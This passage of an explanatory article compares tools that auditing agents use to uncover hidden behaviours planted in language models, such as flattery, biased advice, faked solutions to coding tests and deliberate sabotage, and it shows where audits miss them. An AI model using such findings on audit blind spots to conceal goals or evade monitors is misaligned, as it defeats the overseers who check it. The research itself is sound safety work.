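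Four teams are too few to show whether combining tools helped. If three of four teams succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. Teams also differ in skill, and a team that succeeds with five tools might have needed only one of them. If three teams had a certain tool and only one team failed, the team without the tool would have a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed, even if the tool made no difference.

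The same teams can't fix this by repeating the game with one tool removed, because they already know the answer. Recruiting enough new experts for a meaningful result is nearly impossible, according to Anthropic's July 2025 research post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. But an AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the previous one.

### Chat plus one tool

Sheshadri and colleagues used agents to compare tools on 56 target models, all built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers taught each target its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

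The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It could always chat with the target and had at most one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each overall success rate comes from 896 runs, with 16 for each target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
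|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The top three tools work without access to the target's internals. The first, text completion, has the target continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format. The second has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third is the prefill attack that worked so well on the secret-keeping models. All three did about as well as chat alone when the agent had to write its own prompts. They were much more useful when a helper model wrote up to 100 prompts at once, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. This extra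 work didn't count toward the agent's token limit, so part of the gain may come from asking the target many more questions.

The interpretability tools did less well. The logit lens and a sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of target. Honesty steering, which adds numbers to the target's activations to make it more honest, cut success by 13 points. The two strongest tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, and a form of steering based on prefills. Each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

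The target's training mattered at least as much. For targets trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For targets trained on conversations with the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. For targets given the stronger training, which explicitly penalized confessions, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The four groups of targets are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Without honesty steering, the remaining four tools would average about 3 points above chat alone.

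These figures measure what one extra tool adds to chat. No agent had two extra tools, so the experiment can't show what a full dashboard would do, or whether a sparse autoencoder would help an agent that already had text completion. A combination would have little room to improve on the targets trained on documents, where text completion with generated prompts succeeded 83 to 87% of the time. On the targets trained on conversations, that method succeeded only about 31% of the time, a figure inferred from its overall rate. A combination might help more there, but on the hardest of those targets no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

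### Gains on one behaviour, losses on another

One target was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. Agents that could only chat with the target found this in 1 run out of 16, and agents with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. In the autoencoder's output, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it questioned the target about AI policy until the bias emerged.

By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from hundreds of tool-target pairs, and the target was among the 12 they had used to tune their tools. Activation oracles found the same bias in 14 runs, and two of the tools with generated prompts found it in 15, so the autoencoder wasn't the best tool for this target.

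One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the interpretability tools helped. It did better with a different tool, which made the target write the user's messages. The target invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had taught the behaviour.

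Petri's summaries are the clearest example of how an extra source can hinder an audit. Petri holds conversations with the target based on 106 preset scenarios, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
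| Withholds information that might lead to animals being harmed | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Both together | 77 of 128 runs | 78 of 128 runs |

The combined totals hide two large effects. An agent that always got the better of the two results would have succeeded in 101 runs. The agents with Petri could still have found the animal-welfare behaviour, because they could chat with the target as before. Their loss resembles the one on the donut trigger in the trojan survey, but limits on working memory for pictures can't explain it here, since the agents were reading text.

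### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without running an investigation. In one test, they gave a language model a batch of the tool's output and asked for ten predictions. In another, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's success. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

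Agents often left their tools unused, and some used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing new. Generating the prompts automatically helped because agents no longer had to write them.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation, a topic that agents with only chat almost never raised. Honesty steering also produced false leads, because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have. On the easiest group of targets, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering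 by 11.

Even agents that saw good evidence sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis. For the target that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. Agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the target was writing answers to fit the known tests. Another target became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Some data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study made a similar mistake with the spike at age 38.

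If an agent neglects a tool, a designer can run it automatically, but a poor tool would then distract the agent more. Running the tool automatically also wouldn't help an agent that reads the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. Adding a view could help that agent only if it showed the same behaviour in a way that ruled out the wrong conclusion.

#### What the scores leave out

The agent had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. A report with one correct prediction and nine false ones counted as a full success, although a developer would have to investigate all ten. Every model also had a flaw, so a tool that produced false leads could lower the score only by wasting the agent's effort, as honesty steering apparently did, whereas in a real audit such a tool would do more harm.

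Agents are also an imperfect substitute for people. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens counted only what the agent wrote, not what its tools returned, so reading 50 summaries used almost none of it. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much effort an extra view would take a person. But Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, so a linked display that records what an auditor has already checked might help an agent more than a person.

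### Several investigations instead of several views

In a single investigation, Anthropic's 2025 agent could chat with the model from the human auditing game, search that model's training data and use interpretability tools. It found the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs. One of the agent's main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses.

Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so both success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

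Much of the improvement could come from having more attempts. If each investigation has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. An aggregating agent still has to recognize the correct finding among the wrong ones, so the 42% success rate is evidence that pooling works, but it doesn't show that pooling different tools works better than repeating the same investigation.

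The two behaviours in the Petri table allow a rough comparison of ways to run two investigations. If runs are independent, an auditor who uses chat alone in one and Petri's summaries in the other would find the behaviour at least once 85% of the time, on average. Using Petri's summaries in both would also reach 85%, and using chat alone in both would reach 73%. All three options find the behaviour more often than a single investigation, but they use twice the budget and twice the guesses. Using different tools mainly protects an auditor who doesn't know which one suits the target.

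Pooling can also hide evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five versions of a Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with a summary report and average scores for each model. The report and scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but those warnings were lost when the system combined thousands of summaries, many of which described unrelated misbehaviour.

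A human researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 attempts, on average. Because two of the models were benign, this was a better test of false alarms than AuditBench. The researcher found warning signs in the benign models but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

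This audit used records of behaviour rather than interpretability views, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and it was a single game with one human auditor. But it gives a practical reason to link summaries to the evidence behind them. An auditor would have missed two saboteurs with only the overall report, and would have struggled to find the important transcripts in time if all 2,100 had been unsorted.

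### Changing the set of tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing a combination of views. They reused the model from the human game and gave an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, different subsets of four sources: chat, a sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data and a new view called a natural language autoencoder.

This new view consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

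$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A description that captures more of what the activation contains should allow a better reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but can include false details, such as quotations that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in themes that recur across neighbouring words.

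| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised success from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable improvement |
| Only the early training data, including the invented documents | No improvement, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Raised success | No reliable improvement |

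The success rates in the top row come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting all the target's habits. The two views seem to describe the same behaviour at different levels, but adding the sparse autoencoder's more specific view didn't reliably help.

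Agents with only the early training data were more successful than agents with all of it, because those with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. With the early data alone, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the new view as almost a distraction when agents had only the early data. The results fit the prediction that combining sources helps when no single source is strong, and adds little or does harm when one source is enough.

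The sparse autoencoder's poor result seems to contradict Anthropic's 2025 post, which described interpretability tools and training-data search as key to winning the game. The results probably differ because the researchers trained the autoencoders differently. The successful one in 2025 was trained on the target's own training data, including the invented documents, while another trained without those documents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful kind may work as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. If so, that autoencoder and a data search give an auditor two routes to the same evidence, so they complement each other less than they seem to.

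The new view's developers also had help that an auditor might lack, because they applied it at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never mentioned reward models. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old one undervalued it. The view helped agents name the underlying objective but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found, so its benefit depends on which of these counts as the flaw.

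### How much depends on the target

A view that fails on one planted flaw may work on another. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained 163 versions of a language model to answer medical questions with a bias related to gender, age or race. One version chose lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent had 15 turns to identify the bias, and each use of an interpretability tool took two of them. On the racial bias, the agent did better with each of the three tools tested than with chat alone, but honesty steering made it less successful on the age bias.

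Chat alone worked best when the target mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the target did this. Similarly, *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of 720 models with planted decision rules, reports that asking a model to explain itself matched or beat every interpretability method when the model's explanations were faithful. A combined display should therefore help more when a model does not explain what it is doing.

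The method used to plant a flaw can also change how views rank. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that interpretability results depend strongly on this method. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of that work with 19 models, the logit lens recovered more from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So a view can look weak partly because training damaged the model being audited. In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the relationship varied with the bias, so researchers can't apply a single correction to all results.

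Some target models barely show the behaviour they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the original Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original did. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained model. Any comparison of tools still needs a check like this, because an agent's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence against its tools if the target hardly ever misbehaves.

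Researchers can study odd behaviour that arises naturally instead of planting flaws. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) changed prompts and measured the effect on such behaviour. One model misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a proposed change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, one at a time.

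None of the three tools improved on reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, so the weakness of AuditBench's small agent can't fully explain the gap. The tools changed the agents' answers, but misleading or incomplete evidence offset the helpful evidence. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not a causal link between them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

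Prediction is easier to score than an open-ended audit, and many of these behaviours were simple mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for finding hidden objectives. But if every view shows the same two facts without showing how they are connected, combining the views won't reveal the connection. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. For the misread program, that test requires two new parameter names and 30 new responses.
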